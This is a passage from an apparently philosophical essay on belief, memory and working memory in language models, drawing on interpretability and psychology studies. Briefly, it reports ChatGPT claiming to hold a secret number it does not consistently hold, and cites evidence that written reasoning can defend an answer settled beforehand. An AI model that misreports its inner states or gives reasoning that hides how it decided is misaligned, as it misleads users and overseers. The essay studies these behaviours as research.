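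The philosopher Gary Bartlett argues in *Occurrent states* (2018) that neither account is adequate and proposes that occurrent states are active states. The activity is within the state itself, and in a person it consists of noticeable changes in the neural properties that make up the state. His companion paper, *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States* (2018), raises a problem for functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do. Nearly everyone agrees that experiences are processes, but a functional state, as philosophers usually conceive of it, can't be a process.

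On a rival account, a mental state is occurrent when it is functionally engaged, meaning that it is causally interacting with other mental states or with the lower-level states that handle input and output. This definition lets functionalists account for occurrent states. It also explains why the distinction between standing and occurrent states matters, because it separates what a mind is doing from what it merely contains.

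| Account of "occurrent" | Texas features | Financial "capital" features | Weights that link Texas to Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious | Unknown | Unknown | Presumably not |
| Manifestation of a disposition | Yes | Yes | No, they are the basis of the disposition |
| Internally active | Yes, as they switch on and off | Yes | No, they don't change during a pass |
| Functionally engaged | Yes | Only if they affect something else | Yes, while the model is using them |

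The Texas features were occurrent on every account that settles the question, so the example doesn't help us choose between accounts. The last column matters more for the proposal that weights hold standing beliefs and activations hold occurrent ones. If being occurrent requires internal change, nothing in the weights can be occurrent, as Chalmers's mapping implies. If it requires only functional engagement, a belief stored in the weights is occurrent while the model uses it.

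Steward (2018), in *Occurrent States*, doubts that we need the category of occurrent states. Events and processes occur, whereas states obtain, so "occurrent state" is a puzzling phrase. Steward discusses the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy's contrast between experience, which is constantly renewed even when a person stares at an unchanging scene, and knowing that 9 and 5 make 14, which simply continues.

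Steward is writing about conscious experience, but the distinction is also useful here. A forward pass is a process that leads from "Dallas" to "Austin", and partway through, the model is in the state of representing Texas. If a judgment is something that happens, it could be the model's coming to represent Texas, and we wouldn't need to decide exactly which numbers in which layer are the judgment.

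### Using a weight and using a belief

The functional account has a problem with dense models, in which every weight in the layers helps process every token. When such a model answers the question about Dallas, the weights that store the capital of Japan also interact with its activations. If causal contact were enough to make a belief occurrent, all of the model's beliefs would be occurrent at every token.

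We can tell whether a model is using a stored fact by asking whether its answer would change if the fact were different. Editing the model to store Houston as the capital of Texas would probably change its answer to the Dallas question, but editing the capital of Japan wouldn't. The model is therefore using the fact about Texas and not the one about Japan, even though it uses all the weights that store both.

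The shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku complicates the test. If the two-step route and the direct route from Dallas to Austin could each produce the answer alone, editing either one would leave the answer unchanged, and the test would wrongly suggest that the model was using neither. Inspector Clouseau's two beliefs about the butler raise the same difficulty, since either was enough for him to conclude that the butler was lying.

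Researchers can get around this by interfering with one route and leaving the other alone, as in the California swap. The shortcut from Dallas was still available, but the model answered "Sacramento", so the route through the represented state was stronger, at least in that case. An intervention like this is better evidence of which belief a model is using than any measurement of how active its parts are.

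### Active content that nobody asserts

A representation that is occurrent on every account may still not be a judgment. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The model was clearly using the "rabbit" representation, since it shaped the whole line, but as a plan for a word rather than a claim about anything.

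Similar cases occur in ordinary recall. In GPT-2, the top-scoring tokens at the position of "Sukarno", the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The presence of the last two is weak grounds for saying that the model had judged Sukarno to be Thai.

One candidate for what must be added to an active representation to make it a judgment is a mechanism that controls whether the model answers. Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer factual questions by default. When a prompt names someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress this default. The model normally declined when given an unknown name, "Michael Batkin", but when researchers switched on the features for known answers, it said that Batkin plays chess.

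This mechanism helps determine whether a model asserts what it represents. But it responds to whether the name is familiar rather than whether the answer is right, and Anthropic reports that it sometimes fails when a model recognizes a name but has nothing else stored about the person. A judgment should involve taking a particular proposition to be true, and familiarity with the proposition's subject is at best a rough substitute for that.

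Reasoning from the representation isn't enough for a judgment either. A person who supposes that Dallas is in California can conclude that the capital of its state is Sacramento, using the supposition exactly as they would use a belief. But someone who was only supposing will drop the assumption when the exercise is over and won't drive to California to find Dallas.

This makes it hard to tell whether the altered Claude judged that Dallas is in California or only supposed it. It answered "Sacramento" after the word "Fact", with no sign that it was pretending, but the researchers had changed only its activations, and its weights still linked Dallas to Texas. With a person, we would look at what they went on to say and do, but a single forward pass doesn't include any later behavior. Someone keeping the kind of thought log Chalmers proposes would often need to look at a longer stretch of the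 model's activity to know whether to write "judges" or "supposes".

### Keeping track of what characters know

Stories are a good test of how models represent claims without endorsing them, because a reader has to keep track of what the characters believe. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) uses simple stories in which two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills one with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds, and the correct answer is "unknown" if that person couldn't have seen it being filled.

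The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 stories whose questions it answered correctly, with further tests on a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model. The researchers ran the model on two related stories and copied some of its activations from one run into the other to see how the answer changed.

Prakash and colleagues found that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. It stores the marks for "second character", "second container" and "second drink" together at the position of "coffee". When Carla and her container appear in the question, the model uses their marks to retrieve the mark for "second drink". It then uses that mark to go back and fetch the word "coffee". The researchers call this kind of step a lookback.

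One experiment shows the two stages using a pair of stories. In the first story, the correct answer was "coffee". The second story had different drinks, and its characters and containers came in the opposite order. Its correct answer was "tea", which came first. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the second story into the first.

- After layer 56, the copied vector changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. By then, the vector contained the drink itself.
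- Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At this stage, the vector contained only something like "the first drink", and in the original story that was beer.

For around 18 layers, the final position held information about where to find the answer, but not the answer itself. At layer 45, the model was partway through answering the question about Carla, but a measurement at the position where it was about to produce "coffee" would not yet have detected the word.

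A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" adds another lookback. The sentence produces an internal marker that the model uses between about layers 24 and 31 to apply what Carla knows to a question about Bob. When the researchers copied in activations from a story where one character could see the other, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. They could not determine exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

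In these stories, a character either knows what is in a container or has no idea, so nobody believes anything false. The model could handle them with one set of facts and a record of which characters have access to which facts. To find out how a model represents a false belief, researchers need a story in which a character is wrong about what is in the container.

### Blue for Anna, red in reality

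Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models very short passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model should then continue "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". They varied the order of the sentences so that a model could not succeed by repeating the last color. The main tests used three open models, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, which answered at least 90% of each kind of question correctly.

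Steele and colleagues searched the activations for a small component that controls which color the model says. When they copied this component from a prompt with a different color, the answer changed to that color. They then tried the component found with questions about Anna's belief on questions about reality, and the reverse, and it worked 87% to 95% as well. The part of the activations that holds the color is therefore almost the same for both kinds of question, and it does not control whose view the model reports. Philosophers' talk of a "belief box" might instead lead us to expect separate machinery for "blue" as Anna's belief and "red" as reality.

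A different component at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router, determines which view the model reports. They copied it from a text about someone's belief about another object of another color into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real color. In all 90 test cases, the model switched to "blue", the color Anna believed the cup to be, rather than giving the color from the other text. The router therefore carried an instruction about which view to report, but no color.

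There is a separate router for reality. Using one router in place of the other had at most 16% of the effect in these three models. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2 during normal operation cut its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality router cut its accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2.2%.

In one Qwen model, a simple classifier could determine with perfect accuracy, from the activations at the color word, whether the color described Anna's belief or reality. So the model still has information about where each color came from, but the component that holds the color doesn't use it to choose the answer.

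Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model has to infer from what a character saw. When the model had to infer the belief, changing whose painting the character saw changed the belief it attributed to her in about 99% of cases. Information about what she saw had almost no effect on stated beliefs. Yet both kinds of belief ended up largely sharing the same component for the color.

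These results come from a few sentence templates and models of 7 to 14 billion weights, which are small by today's standards. If they hold more widely, they suggest that it is a mistake to look for judgments in a special place inside a model. The same representation of "blue" can serve as Anna's opinion or as a fact, depending on what the model does with it when a question arrives. This fits the idea behind the belief-box metaphor, that taking something to be true is a matter of the role a representation plays.

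The experiment separates two things the model represents, but the model may endorse neither. When Steele and colleagues left out any mention of Anna or of facts and wrote only "The cup is", the models gave the real color 75% to 100% of the time, which could suggest that the model itself judges the cup to be red. But the cup is part of a made-up story, and so is the sentence "In reality the cup is red". A model can report what is true in the story without believing it, just as someone reading a detective novel can keep the inspector's theory apart from the real solution while knowing that there was no murder.

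Steele and colleagues take no position on whether these states are beliefs. They mention four criteria from the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. No router could meet these by itself, since coherence, for example, depends on how a model handles many related claims.

### Retrieved or rebuilt

The warehouse model is a good description of how models recall things from the prompt. In the story about Bob and Carla, the word "coffee" is stored at its own position before the question appears, along with marks used to find it. When the question requires the word, the model copies it to the end, and the original stays in place.

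Recall from the weights is closer to the 1980s connectionist picture, in which a network re-creates a pattern instead of fetching a copy. The model builds associations with the subject over many layers before attention brings out one of them. In the Dallas example, it reached the answer by two routes at once.

Psychologists have said much the same about people. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described asking English readers to retell a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts". They left out what was strange to them and changed other details to suit their own culture, so that canoes became boats. He concluded that remembering is largely reconstruction. Ulric Neisser later compared it to the way a paleontologist rebuilds a dinosaur from a few bones.

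The best evidence for this comes from errors. If people simply retrieved copies, we would expect them to forget things but not to remember things that never happened. In 1995 Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired". Around half the time, depending on the experiment, people recalled hearing "sleep", which was not on the list. Sukarno's association with Bangkok looks like an early stage of the same sort of mistake, since it supplies something that would fit. Claude's claim that Michael Batkin plays chess is a finished example.

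But the parallel with human memory is looser than these examples suggest. Frederic Bartlett studied memory for stories, and much of the later research is about events, whereas most people recall the capital of France the same way every time. Rebuilding can also be reliable. A calculator works out 36 plus 59 afresh each time and always gets 95. A model with fixed weights rebuilds the same activations every time it receives the same prompt, while a person's mood, expectations and recent experience can affect what they remember.

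The warehouse model is still partly right about weights, since the success of fact editing means that recall depends on something stored and specific to the fact. If human memory is reconstructive, people may not recall facts by fetching copies either, in which case the fact that models don't is no reason to deny that they have standing beliefs. A representationalist could say that the weights hold the belief that Austin is the capital of Texas, but would have to accept that this belief looks nothing like the judgment the model makes from it.

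## Whether the context window is a working memory

Recall from the prompt fits the warehouse model better than recall from the weights does, but that alone doesn't justify engineers' usual description of the context window as a working memory. A person's working memory holds only a few things, which the person is using or about to use, while a prompt can contain a whole novel, most of it irrelevant to the next word.

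### Reading one fact from the cache

To use the keys and values that earlier tokens left in the cache, an attention layer computes

softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V

Here q is the current token's query, K is the table of saved keys, V is the table of saved values, and d is the length of each key. The layer scores each saved token by multiplying the query by that token's key, number by number, and adding up the results. It divides the scores by √d because they would otherwise grow too large when the keys are long. Softmax turns the scores into shares by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share.

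A toy version of the conversation with the user whose brother is allergic to peanuts has only four saved tokens. Each key has four numbers, so √d is 2. When the model is about to name the food to leave out of the recipe, its query is (4, 0, 2, 0). When the user goes back to her taxes, the query is (0, 4, 0, 0).

| Saved token | Key | Score, food question | Share | Score, tax question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
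| peanuts | (2, 0, 2, 1) | 6 | 97.3% | 0 | 0.2% |
| tax | (0, 3, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.2% | 6 | 87.7% |
| late | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.7% | 4 | 11.9% |
| dinner | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 2 | 1.8% | 0 | 0.2% |

As expected of a standing belief, the entry for "peanuts" is the same for both questions, but its share drops from 97.3% to 0.2% because the query is different.

A real model makes many such comparisons in every layer, so a token that one comparison ignores may get a large share in another. A better test, which also worked for facts in the weights, is whether the output would change if the stored item were different. Changing "peanuts" to "shellfish" would change the recipe but probably not the next line of tax advice. By that test, most of a long prompt is unused most of the time, so the prompt looks more like a standing store that lasts for one conversation than like occurrent thought.

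A context window can be a standing store without being a store of beliefs, since prompts also contain fiction, mistakes and lies. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down everything he needs to remember. They argued that an address in his notebook can be one of his standing beliefs, partly because he always has the notebook with him, can easily consult it, and automatically endorses what he finds there. A context window is even easier to consult, but a model that automatically endorsed everything in it would believe whatever anyone typed.

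### What psychologists mean by working memory

*Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) describes the usual way of applying Alan Baddeley's theory to these systems, which treats the language model as the central executive and the context window as the buffer. However, Baddeley's theory has several buffers, one for speech, one for visual material and, since 2000, an "episodic" buffer that combines information from different sources. The main evidence for separate buffers is that people can do a verbal task and a visual task together more easily than two verbal ones. A typical transformer that accepts pictures turns them into the same kind of vectors as words and stores the keys and values for both in one cache. The separate buffers, the most distinctive part of Baddeley's theory, therefore have no obvious counterpart in such a model.

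Nelson Cowan thinks of working memory as the currently activated part of long-term memory, with a small focus of attention inside it. This fits the case where a prompt mentions Iron Man and the early layers bring up "Marvel" and "Stark" from the weights. It doesn't fit the brother's allergy, which was never in the weights. In Cowan's account, people can also form new links between activated items, and a model needs something similar to use a fact it has just read.

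To remember that the square was green and the circle was blue, a person has to bind each color to its shape. Klaus Oberauer argues that interference between such temporary bindings is much of what limits working memory. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for these bindings in language models, using almost the same example. They found that models attach matching "binding ID" vectors to an entity and its attribute, so a model can find the square's color by looking for the color with the square's ID. They observed this in every sufficiently large model in two families. The closer together two IDs were, the harder it was for the model to distinguish them.

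A later paper, *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), reports that models track the order in which entities and attributes appear, and that this plays a crucial part in matching them. The marks for "second character" and "second drink" in the story about Carla's coffee record this kind of order. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which used sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", found that position becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists, where models also rely on the words themselves. Of the psychologists' theories, Oberauer's is the closest to what researchers have found inside a transformer.

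Long-term working memory is a better match for the context window as a whole. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch proposed it in 1995 to explain how experts seem to exceed the usual limits of working memory. One student, known as SF, practiced for more than 200 hours and raised the number of digits he could repeat from seven to about 80. He was a runner and remembered groups of digits as race times. Ericsson and Kintsch argued that people like SF store the material in long-term memory and keep active only a few cues for retrieving it quickly. In a transformer, a query acts as a cue, and the rest of the prompt is stored in the cache. But SF's method worked only for digits and didn't improve his memory for letters, while a model can do this with almost any text.

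Khan and Lipizzi extend the idea to stores outside the model. They argue that whether a store counts as working memory depends on how fast it is compared with one step of reasoning. In one experiment, they gave AI agents a fixed time budget for checking a store of past actions. When a lookup took about a tenth of a millisecond, the agents repeated none of 12 actions. When it took 110 milliseconds, a single lookup exceeded the budget, and the agents repeated 7.2 of 12 actions on average. This is unsurprising, but it shows that whether stored information is usable for a task can depend only on how long it takes to reach.

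Neuroscience also offers a parallel. Liang and colleagues say that the brain retains information over short periods through both continuing activity and the strength of connections between neurons. On the "activity-silent" hypothesis, connections alone can hold an item for a while with little or no firing. In 2017 Michael Wolff and colleagues asked people to remember two patterns and then flashed an irrelevant image during the delay. From the brain's response, they could decode even the pattern people weren't attending to, which they couldn't decode just before the flash. Critics reply that weak activity may have been there all along. A saved key in a transformer is a much clearer case of information stored without activity until a signal arrives, because it is a list of numbers that nothing changes.

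Khan and Lipizzi also quote Zachary Mainen's objection to comparing context windows to working memory: "the mechanisms differ too deeply for that comparison to carry weight." They agree that the mechanisms differ and use "working memory" only for a role in the system. But the context window plays only part of that role, because it keeps the material available while the forward pass selects and combines it.

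### A million tokens and four chunks

Cowan estimates that people can hold about four chunks in the focus of attention. A chunk is any unit the person already knows, such as a word or a familiar chess position. Liang and colleagues note that the context windows of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 hold on the order of a million tokens. By this measure, a model has hundreds of thousands of times more working memory than its user.

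This comparison is unfair because the same task can require different things of a person and a model. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gives both the n-back task. In one version, they see a series of letters and decide whether each letter matches the one before it. A person has to remember each letter after it disappears, while a model still has all the letters in its context. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore object in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that such tests confuse keeping something in mind with looking it up.

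Models can also have trouble looking up information in the context window. In the best-known early experiment, Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 75.8% of the time when that document came first, 63.2% when it came last, and 53.8% when it was tenth. With no documents at all, it did slightly better than when the answer was in the tenth.

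People also remember the first and last items of a list best, but partly for a different reason. In a 1966 experiment by Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz, 30 seconds of counting after the list removed the advantage of the last words but not that of the first. The last words had apparently been in a short-term store that the counting filled with something else. A model's cache doesn't lose items this way. It preserves the middle documents as well as the last, so if a model does better with the last one, it must be because of how it reads its context.

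GPT-3.5-Turbo is long obsolete, and context windows are now much larger. Liang and colleagues still list the bias toward the first and last items as a weakness of context windows, but most of the newer evidence is about what happens when the context contains several answers and only one is current.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates in which each new value replaced an earlier one, such as a patient's blood pressure readings of 120, then 128, then 125. They then asked for the latest value. Accuracy fell toward zero roughly log-linearly, dropping by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. Tracking more items or using longer values had a similar effect. Telling the models to forget the old values, or to focus on the latest ones, barely helped.

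*Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that models err systematically, by giving values that later ones have overwritten. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older material disrupts memory for newer material. People suffer from it too, but Wang and Sun note that people cope much better with tasks like this one. They attribute the difference to people's ability to unbind an old association before forming a new one.

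The most extensive comparison, *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), tested 39 models for both proactive interference and its opposite, retroactive interference, in which newer material disrupts memory for older material. Proactive interference was stronger in every model, by an average of 1.73 standard deviations. People learning pairs of words typically show the reverse. When the models failed to give the newest value, they tended to give one from near the beginning. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty.

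*Learning to Forget* attributes the problem to the design of attention, which includes every cached entry in every computation and cannot inhibit particular ones. That claim is too strong as stated, since attention reduced the weight on "peanuts" to 0.2% in the toy case. But it could do so only because the key for "peanuts" was unlike the query, whereas an outdated blood pressure reading has nearly the same key as the current one.

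Suppose the current value gets a score of 6 and each outdated value gets 4. With one outdated value, the current one gets 88% of the attention. With ten it gets 42%, and with 100 only 7%, even though it still has the highest score. To stay at 88% against 100 outdated values, its lead would have to grow from 2 to about 6.6. Real models may fail for other reasons, but the arithmetic shows how outdated values can take most of the attention even when the context window is nearly empty.

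A transformer can't remove an entry from its own cache, whereas a person who learns a new phone number can stop using the old one. *Memory for Large Language Models* classes the cache as implicit memory because the architecture fixes how the model reads it and gives the model no separate control over updates. The model can only add text, such as a statement that the earlier values are wrong, and rely on attention to give those values less weight.

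### Think of a number and don't tell me

In Twenty Questions, one player picks an object, remembers it, and checks each question against it. Researchers have asked language models to do the same, because it seems to test most directly whether they can hold a thought that isn't in the text.

Huang and colleagues asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. Each conversation then contained a single question, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?", and they ran each of the ten questions 200 times. A player may prefer some numbers to others, but must pick exactly one. If P(4) is the probability of picking 4, it is also the probability of answering "yes" to 4, so

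P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. These models answered "no" to nearly every number, including whichever one they were supposed to have picked. One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, with 1.085, but this seems to have been luck. When the range was 1 to 3, its total was 2.18, so it typically said "yes" to two of the three numbers. When the range was 1 to 20, its total was 0.08.

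These models are old now, but the problem persists. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (November 2026), Kocakir and Ugurdag reported five games in which ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to have picked a secret five-digit number. The player guesses a number and learns how many of its digits are in the right place and how many are elsewhere in the secret. ChatGPT contradicted itself in every game, first doing so between the fourth and seventh guesses. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the researchers guessed 73685, it said only two digits were right. At the end of four games, it named a number that conflicted with most of its answers. At the end of the other, it said it had forgotten the number.

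Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, used a stricter test with four open models. After four turns of Hangman, they split the conversation into several copies. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fit all the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the others. They ran the same test on a game in which the model plays a patient and a medical student has to work out the illness.

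| What the model could consult | Passed, Hangman | Passed, diagnosis game |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and memory software that retrieves notes about it | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A short private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The models did well at Hangman once they had somewhere to write the secret down. The diagnosis game was harder, and one of the four models scored 20% or less whatever memory it had.

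A model needs somewhere to write down a secret number because sampling each token is the only random step, apart from tiny rounding differences, and the weights and the tokens so far determine everything in the cache. If the model replies only "Done" when asked to pick a secret number, every run with that same text has the same cache, so one run can't hold a 3 while another holds an 8.

Shkolnikov (2026) confirmed this in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* with versions of Gemma and Qwen released this year. When the models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply "DONE", their later answers about which one they had chosen were spread over all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice instead, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, so they could keep track of a choice once there was one.

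Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that a model limited to the public conversation can't play Hangman properly. Suppose "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit the pattern on the board, and the player guesses J. The right answer is yes if the secret word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the model has only the conversation to work from, and that is the same in both cases, so its answer can't depend on which word it picked.

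The proof rules out only a secret that varies from game to game while the text stays the same. A model that picked "jazz" every time someone opened a game with the same words would never contradict itself, and a player who didn't know this pattern still couldn't tell what the word was. The secret would come from the model's weights and the opening message, without being written anywhere. GPT-4o was close to having a fixed secret. When Huang and colleagues reduced the randomness of its output, it answered "yes" to the number seven about 90% of the time and "yes" to nearly everything else almost never.

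So these tests mainly check whether a model can make a private random choice, which people can do because the choice leaves a trace in the brain. In Robert Audi's terms, a model that has just said "Done" has at most a disposition to name some number, but we would ordinarily say that a person who says it already has a number in mind.

A host can even play perfectly without a secret number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated such a host, which always gave an answer that fit at least one remaining number. Games against it lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against an honest host. A future model could therefore pass every test of consistency just by being good at logic.

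Poor logic can also make a model fail when nothing is hidden. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games, which they attribute to the lack of a persistent hidden state. But when they reminded it of the object at every step and gave it the correct order of the objects by size, weight and so on, it still succeeded in only 27.5% of games, so most of the failures in this game must have another cause.

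### Thinking about aquariums

Anthropic's Jack Lindsey (2025) ran a different kind of experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He told Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In another condition, he told them *not* to think about the word. As the models wrote, he measured how closely their activations matched a vector representing the word.

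The models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but in both cases they represented it above the baseline. People similarly find it hard not to think of a white bear when told not to. In the more recent Claude models, the word was represented in the middle of the network, but the representation disappeared by the last layer, where the model selects its next token, and had no effect on what the model wrote.

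*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports the same effect in 14 open models, including one with only about 0.3 billion weights, and finds no clear tendency for it to grow or shrink with size. The paper suggests that the instruction marks the sentence as something that certain attention heads should connect with "aquariums", and that those heads then bring the word in at each token. This mechanism has not yet been traced, but an ability this widespread in tiny models is unlikely to require any awareness of one's own thoughts.

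If that is right, the model holds the thought by rereading the instruction. The word "aquariums" is in the prompt the whole time, so the experiment can't show that a model can retain something that was never written down. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* adds a third condition that never mentions the word, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of reading "aquariums". Lindsey's experiment does show that part of a context can be active while the model writes about something else. Being active in this way is closer to having something in mind than merely being in the prompt is, and people who equate the whole context window with working memory leave out this distinction.

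Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a case of unwritten thought. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply. When they asked about it in the next turn, Claude said it had been an accident. They then repeated the conversation, but added a pattern for "bread" to the activations at a point *before* the word appeared. This time Claude accepted the word as its own. The text was the same in both cases, so Claude's answer must have depended on earlier activations. Although the researchers had planted the pattern, the experiment suggests that a model can check its output against saved traces of what it had been about to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

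In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a small set of active concepts that looks more like human working memory than the context window does. For every word in a model's vocabulary, they found the change in the activations that would make the model more likely to say that word now or later. They averaged this over a thousand texts to find patterns that make a word available in general, whether or not the model goes on to say it. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at once. The researchers use the name J-space for the part of the activations made up of these patterns.

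When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the words "halfway" and "done" became active at suitable moments, though neither was in the prompt or the answer. When a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, one of the active words was "damn". With the J-space suppressed, a model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

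This fits Cowan's small focus of attention rather well, and Baddeley and Hitch's "work space" too, since the model seems to need these concepts for reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the brain's global workspace, the shared channel that on their theory makes information available for reasoning and report. Gurnee and colleagues, however, emphasize that the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel in loops, whereas a transformer's information moves through the layers only once for each token. If a concept remains active from one token to the next, the model must have computed it again, using what earlier tokens left in the cache.

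Their method also finds only concepts that match a single token, so it probably misses some of what is there. A list of active words also doesn't show what the model is doing with them. "Aquariums" didn't express a judgment, though "halfway" might express one about how far the count has got.

### Whether written reasoning is inner speech

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic contrasts this text with the J-space, which lets a model use a concept without writing it down. The written reasoning may resemble inner speech, the silent self-talk people use to rehearse a phone number or work through a problem.

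Huang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what writing out steps adds. They asked models to imagine four numbers and then, as in a magician's trick, follow steps such as repeating the numbers, moving some to the end, setting one aside and discarding others. The last number left should equal the one set aside, whatever the starting numbers. Without written reasoning, most models got this right less than 6% of the time, and the best did so 26% of the time. Several models did better when they could write out their steps, succeeding 17% to 33% of the time. Among models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 96.7%, but o4-mini succeeded in only 36%.

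Writing helps here in two ways. It turns an imagined number into a token, so later steps have a particular choice to use. It also gives the model more steps, because each new token goes through all the layers again and can build on the results of the previous ones. Inner speech does something like the second for people, who find long chains of reasoning easier when they can put each step into words.

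People rely less on inner speech than language models rely on the text in their context window. The students in Baddeley and Hitch's 1974 experiment reasoned only a little more slowly while repeating the word "the", which makes it hard to talk to oneself silently. They could still hold a sentence in mind and work on it. Models can also do short reasoning without writing out the steps, as when Claude went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but they depend on text for long calculations, much as most people depend on paper.

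Paper is also a better comparison because a model's written reasoning remains word for word for as long as it is in the context, while inner speech fades in seconds unless the person repeats it. The model can go back to the fourth line of a calculation after writing 300 more. A mistake in that line also remains, and it can interfere with the correction, just as an outdated blood pressure reading can.

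Written reasoning doesn't always show how someone reached a conclusion, since they may have made up their mind first. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) looks for this in a small model, Qwen3-8B, by examining its activations at several points between the start of its reply and its stated answer. It reports preliminary evidence that the answer is sometimes settled before the model has written its reasoning. In those cases, the model would have formed something like a judgment without writing it out, and its text would be defending that judgment.

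Whether written reasoning can serve as memory also depends on the product. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that many systems delete the model's private reasoning after each turn. A model might write "my secret number is 73685" in its reasoning, tell the user that it has picked a number, and have no record of the number when the user makes a first guess. Newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers keep it, so a model with the same weights can hold a secret in some apps but not others.

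## What kind of belief changes when the context changes

If a user shows a language model a convincing news report that France has moved its capital to Lyon, the model may well answer "Lyon" for the rest of the conversation. Any standing belief in its weights stays the same. But the new answer is more than a passing thought, because the model will give it again 50 messages later. It isn't obvious whether the model has changed its mind or, if it has, what kind of state has changed.

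### Whether beliefs have to be revisable

Many philosophers take it for granted that beliefs respond to evidence. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, argues for a version of this claim:

1. People are rationally required to revise a belief when they have strong enough evidence against it.
2. They can be required to do this only if they are capable of it.
3. So people are capable of revising any belief they hold in response to strong enough evidence.

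The first premise sets beliefs apart from other attitudes. A woman who passes the time in a dull talk by imagining that she rules Sweden has excellent evidence that she doesn't, but she would not be irrational to keep imagining it. Helton supports the second premise by pointing out that we don't fault a two-month-old baby for failing to notice that a drawing of a human body is inaccurate.

On this view, stubborn people can be capable of revising beliefs they never give up. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still breakable, even though it won't break when someone hits it. Similarly, parents who refuse to accept that their child shoplifted may be capable of accepting it, even if their feelings always get in the way. To count as revision, the change also has to come about in the right way. Someone revises a belief if he stops believing that there are no aliens because he reads in a reliable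 newspaper that the government has captured one. But if he falls off his chair in shock at the report and loses the belief through a blow to the head, he hasn't revised it.

According to Helton, a view that no evidence could ever change is not a belief, no matter how sincerely the person endorses it or how much they act on it. This applies even if the person first formed the view on good evidence.

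The information in a deployed model's weights looks like an extreme case of this. The model learned it from a great deal of text, but a user can't change it by writing to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the worry that, on Helton's premises, language models therefore have no beliefs.

One could reply that frozen weights are like the padding around the glass. The weights would change if the developer resumed training, so perhaps the model can still revise what they contain. Helton's test is whether the view could change while the thinker's psychological mechanisms stay the same, and it's unclear whether training is one of a deployed model's mechanisms or something a developer does to it from outside. A sleeping person can't take in evidence either, but she will wake up on her own, whereas a deployed model can't ordinarily start its own training.

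### What a conversation can revise

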